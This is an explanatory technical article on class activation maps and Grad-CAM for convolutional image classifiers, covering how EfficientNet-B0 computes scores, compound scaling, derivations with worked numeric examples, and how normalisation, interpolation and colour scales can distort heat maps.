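# Class activation maps: what they show about where an image classifier looks, and whether they can compare scaling methods

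## How does a convolutional classifier work, and how is it scaled up?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which learn the task from a large collection of labelled images. They are usually judged by accuracy, the share of new images they label correctly. Accuracy doesn't show what in the image led to the label. According to *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification*, a network trained on photographs of skin lesions may learn to rely on rulers, image borders or colour charts and still score well on its own dataset. A dermatologist would want to know whether the network based its diagnosis on the lesion or on something else in the photograph.

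A class activation map (CAM) is a heat map that divides a network's score for one label among the regions of the image. Researchers use it to check which regions contributed to the label. They also compare the maps of several networks to argue that one way of enlarging a network leads it to use more relevant detail. The best-known comparison of this kind is in Tan and Le's *EfficientNet* (2019). Both uses depend on how a network gets from an image to a label, and on what changes inside the network when engineers enlarge it. EfficientNet-B0, the smallest network in Tan and Le's paper, is a good example because its family is still widely used. *NeuroPlast* lists EfficientNet and two older designs, ResNet and DenseNet, as the most common choices in medical image classification.

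### From image to label

B0 takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Its first layer slides 32 small filters over the image, each a block of learned weights 3 pixels high and 3 wide. At each position, the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The total is high where the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge of a certain slope. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, so the layer has 32 channels, each with one feature map. Because the filters move two pixels at a time, the feature maps measure 112 × 112.

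Later layers apply the same operation to the feature maps of the layer before. In the network's code in TensorFlow (2024), Google's machine-learning library, 16 blocks of layers follow the first layer. Four of these blocks also move their filters in steps of two, which shrinks the grid from 112 positions a side to 56, 28, 14 and finally 7. Meanwhile, the number of channels a block produces rises from 16 to 320. One more layer turns the 320 channels into 1,280 and keeps the 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 positions on this last grid is called a cell and holds 1,280 numbers, one from each feature map.

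Global average pooling then replaces each feature map with its average over the 49 cells. This reduces 62,720 numbers to 1,280 and discards information about where each pattern occurred. For each class, a linear layer multiplies the 1,280 averages by that class's 1,280 weights, then adds the products and a constant to give the class score, or logit. With 1,000 classes, this layer has 1.28 million weights, about a quarter of the 5.3 million in the whole network. Finally, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all of them. A class whose score is one point higher than another's gets a probability about 2.7 times as high, however high or low the two scores are.

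Because pooling and the linear layer only average, multiply and add, the class score can be traced back to the individual cells. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) did this in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* to obtain the class activation map.

The weights come from training on ImageNet. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they built this benchmark for a competition that had run every year since 2010. The version used in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) has 1,000 classes, 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose highest-scoring class is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet remains a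 standard measure for new designs, such as the one in *VisionHOPE* (2026).

Tan and Le report a top-1 accuracy of 77.1% for B0 in their main results and 77.3% in a later comparison. *MAPS* (2026) lists 77.69% for the copy in TorchVision, a widely used library. Two copies of one architecture can thus differ by about half a percentage point, which matters when a scaling method improves accuracy by only a point or two.

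### How much of the image one cell depends on

The receptive field of a cell is the part of the input image that can influence it. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives a formula for its width. The width is one pixel plus a term for each layer: the width of the layer's filter minus one, multiplied by the step sizes of all the layers before it. B0's first layer adds 2 pixels. A filter 5 wide on the 14 × 14 grid adds 4 × 16 = 64 pixels, because neighbouring positions on that grid are 16 pixels apart in the image. Over all of B0's layers, the formula gives a width of 851 pixels.

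The image is only 224 pixels wide, so every cell, even one in a corner, can respond to any pixel in it. This is normal for newer networks. Araujo and colleagues computed the width of the receptive field, the region of the image that a cell can respond to, as 195 pixels for AlexNet and 212 for VGG-16, two early designs, but 483 for the 50-layer ResNet and 1,507 for the 152-layer one.

In B0, distant pixels can also affect a cell through the squeeze-and-excitation step in each block. This step averages each feature map over its entire area and uses the averages to strengthen or weaken whole channels (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021, *Revisiting ResNets*). A change in one corner of the image can therefore alter the numbers in the opposite corner of the grid.

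Pixels near the centre of the receptive field influence a cell more than those near the edge, because they have more paths through the layers to it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that in deep networks this influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve, and that the area with real influence is only a fraction of the theoretical field. Their analysis is older than EfficientNet and does not cover the squeeze-and-excitation route. It still gives a reason to expect that a cell mostly reflects the part of the image around its own position, though other parts can also affect it.

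### Depth, width and resolution

An engineer with more computing power than B0 needs can enlarge the network in three ways.

Depth is the number of layers. TensorFlow's code multiplies the number of blocks at each stage by a depth factor, so a factor of two turns 16 blocks into 32. The final grid and the number of channels don't change, but the receptive field grows to 1,799 pixels by the same formula. Tan and Le give the usual reasoning that deeper networks can capture richer and more complex features, but they also point out that adding layers eventually stops helping, since a ResNet with 1,000 layers is about as accurate as one with 101.

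Width is the number of channels in each layer. Doubling B0's width gives it 2,560 feature maps on its last grid instead of 1,280, each still 7 × 7. Tan and Le write that wider networks tend to pick up finer detail and are easier to train, but that very wide, shallow ones have trouble with higher-level features.

Resolution is the size of the input image. Raising it enlarges the feature maps but doesn't change the number of weights, because the same filters slide over a larger image. A 448 × 448 pixel input gives a final grid of 14 × 14, or 196 cells, instead of the 49 cells from a 224 × 224 input. Neighbouring cells still lie 32 pixels apart, but 32 pixels now span half as much of the scene.

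The three changes also add different amounts of computation. *Fast and Accurate Model Scaling* (Dollár, Singh and Girshick, 2021) counts the multiply-and-add operations in a group of *d* identical convolutional layers, each with *w* channels and a grid of *r* × *r* positions. The count is proportional to *d* × *w*² × *r*², since scaling does not change the filter size. Doubling the width quadruples the count because each output channel is computed from every input channel, and doubling both makes four times as many pairs. Doubling the resolution also quadruples the count, because a grid with twice as many rows and columns has four times as many positions. Doubling the depth only doubles the count, because the added layers perform the same number of operations as the original ones.

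The last convolutional layer of EfficientNet-B0 connects 320 input channels to 1,280 output channels at each of 49 cells, which takes 320 × 1,280 × 49, or about 20 million, multiplications. Doubling the width raises this to 640 × 2,560 × 49, or about 80 million. Doubling the resolution instead raises it to 320 × 1,280 × 196, also about 80 million. Adding another layer of the same size would bring the total to about 40 million.

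The table shows the effect of doubling each dimension. The factors for computation, weights and feature-map values follow from Dollár and colleagues' formulas for ordinary convolutional layers. They are approximate for B0 because some filters in its blocks read only one channel each, and the computation for those filters only doubles when width doubles.

| Change | Computation | Weights | Values in feature maps | B0's last grid | Channels on that grid | Receptive field |
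|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 × 7 | 1,280 | 851 pixels |
| Double depth | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 | 7 × 7 | 1,280 | 1,799 pixels |
| Double width | × 4 | × 4 | × 2 | 7 × 7 | 2,560 | 851 pixels |
| Double resolution | × 4 | × 1 | × 4 | 14 × 14 | 1,280 | 851 pixels |

Tan and Le's figures for ResNet-50 support the formula. The original network uses 4.1 billion operations per image. Quadrupling the depth raises this to 16.2 billion, doubling the width to 14.7 billion, and doubling the resolution to 16.4 billion.

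### The compound scaling rule

Tan and Le found that enlarging any one dimension raises accuracy at first and then soon stops helping; for B0 the gains flattened out at around 80%. Their remedy, compound scaling, enlarges all three together. A single number φ sets how much extra computation is available, and the three factors grow as its powers:

depth = 1.2^φ, width = 1.1^φ, resolution = 1.15^φ

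They found the constants with a small grid search on B0, fixing φ at 1 and requiring depth × width² × resolution² to be about 2. The constants give 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² = 1.92, so each step of φ roughly doubles the computation. Per step, the change in depth increases computation by 20%, width by 21% and resolution by 32%. Dollár and colleagues observe that this divides the extra computation roughly evenly among the three dimensions.

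The argument for scaling depth, width and resolution together is that an object in a larger image covers more pixels, so the network needs more layers to enlarge its receptive fields. It also needs more channels to record the finer patterns that become visible. *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) makes the related point that the receptive field limits the size of the features a layer can extract, and that a mismatch between network and input resolution lowers accuracy. The argument for more layers is weak for B0 if the whole receptive field counts, because B0's field of 851 pixels would already cover a 448-pixel image. It makes more sense if only the much smaller central area with real influence counts.

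The experiments support compound scaling better than the intuition does. When Tan and Le widened B0 alone, accuracy soon levelled off, but widening a deeper version with a larger input gave much better accuracy for the same computation. The rule also worked on other networks. With roughly four times the original computation, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.1% by scaling depth alone, 77.7% by width, 77.5% by resolution, and 78.8% by compound scaling, which was 0.7 points better than the best single dimension. On MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, the lead was 0.6 points.

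Applying the method to B0 produced a family of networks up to B7, which reaches 84.3% accuracy with 66 million weights and 37 billion operations per image, compared with B0's 0.39 billion operations. These networks follow the formula only loosely. According to CoCalc's *image classification efficientnet fine tuning*, a copy of a Keras tutorial, the developers picked the sizes by hand, partly because channel counts must be multiples of 8 and partly because memory limits the resolution. In TensorFlow's settings, B7's depth factor of 3.1 corresponds to a φ of about 6.2, while its width factor of 2.0 corresponds to a φ of about 7.3.

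Compound scaling is still used, sometimes in reduced form. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026), for example, enlarges networks for heart recordings by increasing depth and width together. But research since the original rule was introduced has weakened the case for its proportions. Dollár and colleagues found that several scaling strategies give similar accuracy for the same computation. They recommend increasing mainly width, because this adds fewer feature-map values and the network runs faster. Bello and colleagues trained ResNets at many combinations of depth, width and resolution and saw diminishing returns from images larger than 320 × 320. They also reduced the input resolution of the EfficientNets without changing depth or width, and got a better balance of speed and accuracy than the original rule gives.

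They also found that the best scaling strategy depends on the length of training. Adding width worked better in runs of 10 passes through the training data, and adding depth worked better in runs of 350. A rule from a small search on one small network may therefore fail at larger sizes. Training methods can also matter as much as scaling. Better training methods, with no change to the architecture, raised the accuracy of a 200-layer ResNet from 79.0% to 82.2%, a larger gain than ResNet-50 got from compound scaling at four times the computation.

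## How is a class activation map computed?

EfficientNet-B0 computes a class score by averaging each of its final 7 × 7 feature maps and then taking a weighted sum of the averages. Taking the weighted sum at each grid cell first and then averaging over the cells gives the same total. The class activation map is the grid of 49 weighted sums before they are averaged.

### Splitting the class score over the cells

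Number the cells from 1 to n, and let fₖ(i) stand for the value of channel k at cell i. For one class, wₖ is the weight of channel k, and b is the bias, the constant that the linear layer adds. The class score S is

S = Σₖ wₖ × [(1/n) × Σᵢ fₖ(i)] + b

The square brackets contain the average of channel k over the grid. The weight wₖ is the same for every cell, so it can move inside the sum over cells, and the two sums can then change places:

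S = (1/n) × Σᵢ [Σₖ wₖ × fₖ(i)] + b

Now the square brackets contain one number per cell, and these numbers form the map:

M(i) = Σₖ wₖ × fₖ(i)

The class score equals the average of the map's values plus the bias. In B0, a cell with a value of 4.9 adds 0.1 to the score, and a cell with a value of −4.9 subtracts 0.1.

Zhou and colleagues add up each feature map instead of averaging it, and they set the bias to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy. In their version, the cells add up to the class score. Most code averages, as do the formulas in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020). *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) also averages, but keeps the bias. Switching between a sum and an average multiplies every cell of a map by the same number, so the choice matters only when someone compares raw values from grids of different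 sizes.

Computing one map for B0 takes only 1,280 × 49 = 62,720 multiplications, because the feature maps already exist once the network has classified the image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) recommends building the network to apply the linear layer at every cell and pool afterwards, so that it produces a map for each of the 1,000 classes on its way to the scores. This leaves the predictions unchanged and, according to Mucsányi and colleagues, uses negligible extra memory. MONAI, a software library for medical imaging, also applies the linear layer at every cell. This adds the bias to each cell, so the average of the map is the full class score.

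Each image has a separate map for every class. In Zhou and colleagues' example of a domed building, the map for "dome" is bright on the round upper part, and the map for "palace" is bright on the flat part below. Software usually maps the class with the highest score unless the user chooses another. If the network has misclassified the image, this default produces a map for the wrong class, so readers need to know which class a published map is for.

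### A worked example

Suppose a network has a 2 × 2 grid, two channels, two classes and no bias. Channel 1 responds strongly in the top-left cell and nowhere else, and channel 2 responds weakly everywhere. Class A has a weight of 2 for channel 1 and −1 for channel 2. Class B has a weight of 0.5 for channel 1 and 1 for channel 2.

For class A, the top left cell is 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, and each of the other cells is 2 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1. For class B, the top left cell is 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 3, and the others are 1. The last four rows of the table show the two usual ways of rescaling a map for display.

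| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Channel 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Map for class A | 7 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Map for class B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A after min-max normalisation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| B after min-max normalisation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| A after clipping and division by the maximum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
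| B after clipping and division by the maximum | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | |

Pooling first gives the same scores: 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1 for A, and 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.5 for B. The network therefore predicts B, with a probability of 62%, although the peak in A's map is more than twice as high as the peak in B's. Moderate support spread over the whole grid can produce a higher score than a single strong cell.

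Min-max normalisation hides this because both maps become (1, 0, 0, 0). Class B's three weaker cells appear as zero even though they supply half of its score. Someone who saw only the normalised maps would conclude that the network used the same evidence for both classes.

Oh and Noh point out that networks with identical probabilities can have different maps, because softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. Suppose an engineer subtracts 1 from both classes' weights for channel 1. On any image, both scores fall by the average of channel 1, so the probabilities don't change. Here, A's score falls from 1 to 0 and B's from 1.5 to 0.5. But B's map changes from (3, 1, 1, 1) to (−1, 1, 1, 1), so its brightest cell becomes its darkest. A's map minus B's map is still (4, −2, −2, −2). The difference between two classes' maps is therefore a safer guide to why the network scores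 one class above the other.

This doesn't establish whether ordinary training produces large shifts of this kind. Oh and Noh trained a second set of weights that treats each class as an independent yes-or-no question, which removes the ambiguity, and they dropped the negative weights when drawing the maps. On ImageNet, they checked how often a box drawn from the map for the true class matched the object. The share rose from 59.54% to 59.57% for VGG-16 and from 60.80% to 62.68% for ResNet-50. The ambiguity seems to do little harm in these two networks, at least for finding objects.

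### From the map to the picture

A map for B0 is a table of 49 numbers. Programs turn this table into a coloured picture in several steps, and they differ in which steps they take and in what order. *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020), an official Keras example, sets negative values to zero, divides by the maximum, assigns colours, enlarges the result and lays it over the photograph. It takes its channel weights from gradients, but this yields the same picture as CAM for a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer.

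**Clipping** sets every negative cell to zero, which discards the evidence against the class. Oh and Noh use it by default for display. In the example, class A's map becomes (7, 0, 0, 0) and its average rises from 1 to 1.75, so the map no longer accounts for the score. A viewer also can't tell a region that lowered the score from one that had no effect on it.

**Normalisation** rescales every map to the range from 0 to 1. Mucsányi and colleagues note that maps from many images need a common range for consistent comparison. People who use the maps to locate objects also need one, because they apply the same brightness threshold to all images. However, normalisation discards the absolute size of the values. Maps with peaks of 7 and 0.07 both get a peak of 1, so the map for a class with a very low score can look as vivid as the map for the correct class.

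Dividing by the maximum, which usually follows clipping, keeps zero at zero. Min-max normalisation instead moves the lowest value to zero, so a single very low cell can brighten the rest of the map. For example, min-max normalisation turns the values 4, 1, 0 and −1 into 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. If the lowest value were −12 instead, the result would be 1, 0.81, 0.75 and 0, and a cell that contributed nothing would appear three quarters as bright as the peak. A single very high cell darkens the rest of the map. According to *LID 2020* (2020), a report on a competition in learning from imperfect data, a team from Seoul National University therefore measured brightness against a percentile of the map instead of its maximum.

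Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, measured how much the choice of rescaling matters. They took class activation maps from three networks, rescaled them in four ways, drew a box around the bright area and compared it with the true box. Their score is the percentage of images where the boxes overlap enough, averaged over three overlap thresholds, using the brightness threshold that works best for the dataset. On ImageNet, min-max normalisation scored 62.36 and division by the maximum scored 63.50. Replacing the maximum in the min-max formula with the 90th percentile gave 63.57, and replacing the minimum with a low percentile gave 64.18. On a dataset of bird photographs, the four methods scored 61.13, 62.37, 60.23 and 64.29, in the same order. Changing only the rescaling therefore changed the score by about two points on ImageNet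 and four on the bird photographs.

Normalisation also makes it hard to say what a displayed value means. The best description Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) could give in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* was the feature value at a position, before pooling and softmax, relative to the highest value in the image. They doubt that even experts would find this easy to follow. They also object that the displayed values no longer add up to the network's output, and that a displayed zero doesn't mean the network ignores that place. Class B's weaker cells in the worked example illustrate the last point.

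The direction of the scale depends on the software. By default, MONAI's class activation code maps the highest value to 0 and the lowest to 1. The documentation mentions this, but a user who overlooks it and colours high values red will mark the least important regions as the most important.

**Interpolation** enlarges the grid to the size of the image. For B0, it turns 49 values into 224 × 224 = 50,176, so only about one displayed value in a thousand comes from the network, and the smooth outlines come from the interpolation formula. If a B0 heat map seems to follow the edge of an ear 10 pixels wide, that is a coincidence, because neighbouring cells lie 32 pixels apart. Mucsányi and colleagues say that this step has no theoretical justification and that the choice of formula affects the picture. Interpolation places each cell's value over the matching part of the image, but the cell's receptive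 field is usually much larger. Mucsányi and colleagues mention DeepLab, a network whose filters skip pixels in a regular pattern, as a case where this mismatch is visible. Its maps show a checkerboard even when the image contains a single object.

The order of clipping and interpolation also matters, because clipping first makes bright regions look larger. Suppose two neighbouring cells have the values 3 and −1. Interpolating first gives 1 at the midpoint, and the map reaches zero three quarters of the way to the second cell. Clipping first changes −1 to 0, so the midpoint is 1.5 and the map stays positive all the way to the second cell.

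**The colour scale** turns each value into a colour. The Keras example rounds the values to 256 levels and uses a scale called jet, which runs from dark blue through cyan, yellow and red to dark red. AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite images, also uses jet by default. The rounding loses almost no information, but the colours distort the differences between values. Jet is lightest in the middle and darker at both ends, so equal steps in value don't look equal, and the changes of hue can suggest boundaries where the values change gradually. The Keras example also assigns colours before it enlarges the map, so halfway between a dark red cell and a dark blue one it produces purple, which isn't on the scale. AiTLAS enlarges the values first, which would give green at the same point.

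**The overlay** blends the heat map's colours with the photograph to show which part of the scene each colour covers. The Keras example adds 40% of the heat map's colour values to the photograph. Each pixel's colour then depends on both images, so the same map value looks different on a white wall and on dark fur, and a viewer can't read the map's values from the picture with any precision. Comparing two maps requires the original grids and the class scores.

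### Which networks allow the method

The derivation requires that only pooling and one linear layer come after the last convolutional layer. Tan and Le's EfficientNets meet this condition at every size, as do ResNet and DenseNet. Researchers can therefore compute a map from any of these trained networks without changing it, so the map describes the same network whose accuracy they report.

AlexNet and VGG don't meet the condition. In VGG, three fully connected layers follow the convolutional ones. Each unit in the first has a separate weight for every channel at every position, and its total passes through a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative totals to zero. Each cell's contribution to the score therefore depends on the values in all the others, so no fixed set of channel weights can divide the score among the cells.

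Zhou and colleagues therefore removed the fully connected layers from these networks, along with the last pooling layer before them. In their place, they added a convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, followed by global average pooling and a linear layer. They then trained the altered networks further on ImageNet. The altered AlexNet produces a 13 × 13 map, and the altered VGG produces a 14 × 14 map.

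GoogLeNet already ended in average pooling, so the method worked on it directly, but only with a 7 × 7 grid. Zhou and colleagues had found that maps located objects better on a finer grid, so they removed the later convolutional layers from GoogLeNet too, which gave a 14 × 14 grid. They then added the same new layers as in the other networks.

The changes lowered accuracy. The table gives the percentage of validation images that each network misclassified, before and after.

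| Network | Top-1 error, original | Top-1 error, altered | Top-5 error, original | Top-5 error, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 31.2 | 33.4 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9 | 35.0 | 11.3 | 13.2 |
| AlexNet | 42.6 | 51.1 | 19.5 | 26.3 |
| AlexNet with two more convolutional layers | 42.6 | 44.9 | 19.5 | 20.9 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the usual drop in accuracy as 1–2%, which fits the rise in top-5 error for VGG and GoogLeNet better than the rise in top-1 error. AlexNet lost so much accuracy that they added two convolutional layers to compensate. A map from one of these altered networks describes that network and is only indirect evidence about the original, which had different final layers and made different mistakes.

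The altered GoogLeNet made fewer localisation errors than the original, although it classified images less accurately. Zhou and colleagues attribute the better localisation to the finer grid, but the altered network also had new final layers and extra training, so their comparison can't isolate the grid's effect.

### Average or max pooling

Earlier work on locating objects used max pooling, which replaces each feature map with its highest value. Only that value affects the score, so training does not reward the network for responding to other parts of the object. Zhou and colleagues argue that average pooling leads a network to find more of the object. Every cell counts toward the average, and low responses reduce it, so training rewards the network for responding to all the parts that distinguish the class.

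Channel 1 in the worked example has the values (4, 0, 0, 0). If it also responded to a second part of the object, with values of (4, 4, 0, 0), its average would double from 1 to 2, but its maximum would stay at 4. Max pooling can also change the decision. With the original values, max pooling gives class A a score of 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7 and class B a score of 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 3, so A wins. The map also loses its exact meaning, because each channel may have its maximum in a different cell and the map's cells no longer average to the score.

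To test the argument, Zhou and colleagues trained the altered GoogLeNet with each kind of pooling. For each image, they kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected area. A prediction counted as correct if the label was right and the box overlapped enough with the true one. The top-1 localisation error was 56.40% with average pooling and 57.78% with max pooling, and the top-5 errors were 43.00% and 45.26% respectively.

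Part of the 1.38-point top-1 gap comes from the labels, since the network with average pooling also classified slightly better (35.0% error against 35.6%). But it still did better among the images that each network labelled correctly, where the box was right in 67.1% of cases with average pooling and 65.6% with max pooling. The result agrees with the argument, but the effect is small and was measured on only one architecture, without repeated training runs to show how much such figures vary by chance.

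Average pooling has its own bias towards small regions. The Seoul team in *LID 2020* observed that it leads to higher weights for channels that respond in only a few cells. Such a channel has a low average, so it needs a large weight to influence the score, and the map applies that weight to the few cells where the channel responds. Suppose two channels each add 1 to a class score on a 2 × 2 grid. One has the values (4, 0, 0, 0) and a weight of 1, and the other has the values (4, 4, 4, 4) and a weight of 0.25. The first contributes (4, 0, 0, 0) to the map and the second (1, 1, 1, 1), so the concentrated channel produces the map's peak even though both channels add the same amount to the score.

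The team also found that channels with negative weights can respond inside the object and darken parts of it on the map. They changed the pooling to counter the first problem and set negative weights to zero to counter this one. Both changes help a map cover the whole object. But a map without the negative weights leaves out part of the calculation, so its cells no longer average to the score the network used.

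## How do Grad-CAM and later methods differ?

Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild and retrain VGG to compute a class activation map for it. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed that requirement by taking the channel weights from gradients instead of from a final linear layer. Most heat maps published today come from Grad-CAM or a method derived from it. On the last layer of a network like EfficientNet-B0, Grad-CAM normally gives the same map as CAM, with the negative values removed. On other layers or kinds of network, the two can differ, and several of the derived methods measure something else.

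### Grad-CAM step by step

The gradient of a class score with respect to one value in a feature map is the rate at which the score changes when only that value changes. Software computes gradients by working backwards through the network from the score, as it does during training. With n cells, class score S and feature-map values fₖ(i), Grad-CAM has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient ∂S/∂fₖ(i) for every channel k and cell i.
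2. Average each channel's gradients over the cells to get its weight: αₖ = (1/n) × Σᵢ ∂S/∂fₖ(i).
3. Add up the weighted feature maps at each cell and set negative totals to zero: L(i) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × fₖ(i)).

Grad-CAM needs only a gradient, so it works on VGG with its fully connected layers in place. The target can also be something other than a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues drew maps for the words of a caption and for answers to questions about an image.

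Grad-CAM clips negative values to show only what supports the class, on the expectation that negative cells belong to other objects. Without clipping, the share of ImageNet images on which VGG-16's map failed to locate the object rose from 59.65% to 74.98%, so clipping makes sense when the aim is to find objects.

### Why it equals CAM for some networks

For a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, the class score is

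S = (1/n) × Σₖ wₖ × Σᵢ fₖ(i) + b

Raising fₖ(i) by 1 raises S by wₖ/n, whichever cell it is in. The gradient is therefore wₖ/n in every cell of channel k, and so is its average, αₖ. Putting this into step 3 gives, before clipping,

Σₖ αₖ × fₖ(i) = (1/n) × Σₖ wₖ × fₖ(i) = M(i)/n

where M(i) is the class activation map. Grad-CAM is thus CAM divided by the number of cells, with negative values set to zero. Normalisation removes the constant, but before that step the same CAM value looks four times smaller on a 14 × 14 grid than on a 7 × 7 one.

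Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria checked this numerically in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026). Their DenseNet-121 turns a 320-pixel radiograph into a 10 × 10 grid with 1,024 channels and computes scores for 14 findings. On eight radiographs, they compared the class activation map with Grad-CAM multiplied by 100, the number of grid cells. The largest difference was 1.53 × 10⁻⁵, against a peak value of 31.25. That is about one part in two million, as expected from rounding.

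Because of this equality, such a map shows how the evidence summed in the score is distributed over the image, as Chapagai and colleagues point out. It therefore can't serve as an independent check on the network's decision.

### Where the equality fails

The proof requires that only averaging and a linear layer come between the feature maps and the score. B0 applies a nonlinear function to the output of its last convolution, so a program has to read the feature maps after that function. If the program reads an earlier layer, such as one with a 14 × 14 grid, the gradients pass through the remaining blocks and vary from cell to cell.

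The equality also requires the class score, not the probability that softmax computes from it. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, worked out what happens when a program differentiates the probability. Before clipping, the map for class c becomes

p꜀ × Σⱼ pⱼ × (M꜀ − Mⱼ)

where pⱼ is the probability of class j, Mⱼ is that class's Grad-CAM map from its score, and the sum runs over all the other classes. The result is a weighted sum of differences between maps.

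In the worked example from the previous section, class A's map was (7, −1, −1, −1) and class B's was (3, 1, 1, 1). A map of B's score is brightest in the top left cell. A map of B's probability is proportional to B's map minus A's, or (−4, 2, 2, 2), so after clipping, the top left cell is dark and the other three are bright. Both maps are correct, because the top left cell raised B's score but raised A's score more.

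Probabilities cause another problem when the network is almost certain. All the other pⱼ are then close to zero, and the whole map fades. In Cai's example, ResNet-18 labels a photograph "axolotl" with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The map of the score highlights the animal, but the map of the probability doesn't.

### Averaging gradients that vary between cells

Some networks skip the pooling and connect every value on the last grid directly to the class score. Each cell then has its own weight for each channel. Rachel Draelos and Lawrence Carin showed in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong cells in such a network. Their remedy, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each feature-map value by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

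H(i) = Σₖ ∂S/∂fₖ(i) × fₖ(i)

Suppose a network has one channel, a 2 × 2 grid and no bias.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | |
| Weight, which is also the gradient | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | |
| HiResCAM: value × own gradient | 6 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM: value × average gradient of 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The four cells of HiResCAM's map add up to the class score, 2. The top right cell lowered the score by 4, but Grad-CAM makes it the brightest. If the two bottom weights were −1 instead of 1, the score would stay the same, but the average gradient would be 0 and Grad-CAM's map would be blank.

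Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM gives each cell's exact contribution when it is computed at the last convolutional layer and only one fully connected layer follows. With global average pooling, all the gradients in a channel are equal, so HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and CAM give the same map. With several fully connected layers, as in VGG, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has this guarantee.

To compare the methods on photographs, the researchers therefore had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling. They showed 42 online workers pairs of maps from the ResNet without saying which method had produced which. For 16 of 20 object classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map larger. On chest scans where a network had detected a lung abnormality, Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the heart or the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A reader could mistake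 this effect of Grad-CAM's averaging for a fault in the network.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) describes the averaging geometrically. It treats a channel's gradients as a vector with one number per cell. Replacing each number with the average projects this vector onto the uniform vector, which is (1, 1, 1, 1) in the example. The gradients (3, −1, 1, 1) split into (1, 1, 1, 1), which Grad-CAM keeps, and (2, −2, 0, 0), which it discards. The discarded part can have a large effect on the class score. If the channel's top left value rises by 1 and its top right value falls by 1, the score rises by 4, but the total of the Grad-CAM map doesn't change.

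Their proof concerns small changes like this one. Let G be the table of all gradients, with a row for each cell and a column for each channel, and let W be the table of weights that a method uses. A change Δ in the feature maps changes the score by approximately the sum of G × Δ over all entries, and it changes the total of the map by the sum of W × Δ. The gap between these two sums is at most ‖G − W‖ × ‖Δ‖, where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. HiResCAM uses W = G, so its gap is zero. Grad-CAM uses one flat spatial pattern for all channels. Among methods that use a single shared pattern, a singular value decomposition of G gives the pattern with the smallest bound, and Grad-CAM matches that bound only if this pattern is flat.

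The proof compares worst cases, so Grad-CAM may still do better for a particular change. The proof is also about agreement with the gradients rather than locating objects. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues themselves keep only a few spatial patterns and discard over 30% of the squared gradient, because these maps locate objects better than HiResCAM's. These distinctions don't matter for maps from the last layer of an EfficientNet or ResNet, because pooling makes each channel's gradient the same at every position.

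### Methods with other aims

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that propose or analyse class activation maps. The maps are still usually weighted sums of feature maps, but researchers differ in how they choose the weights, which layer they read and what they use the map to explain.

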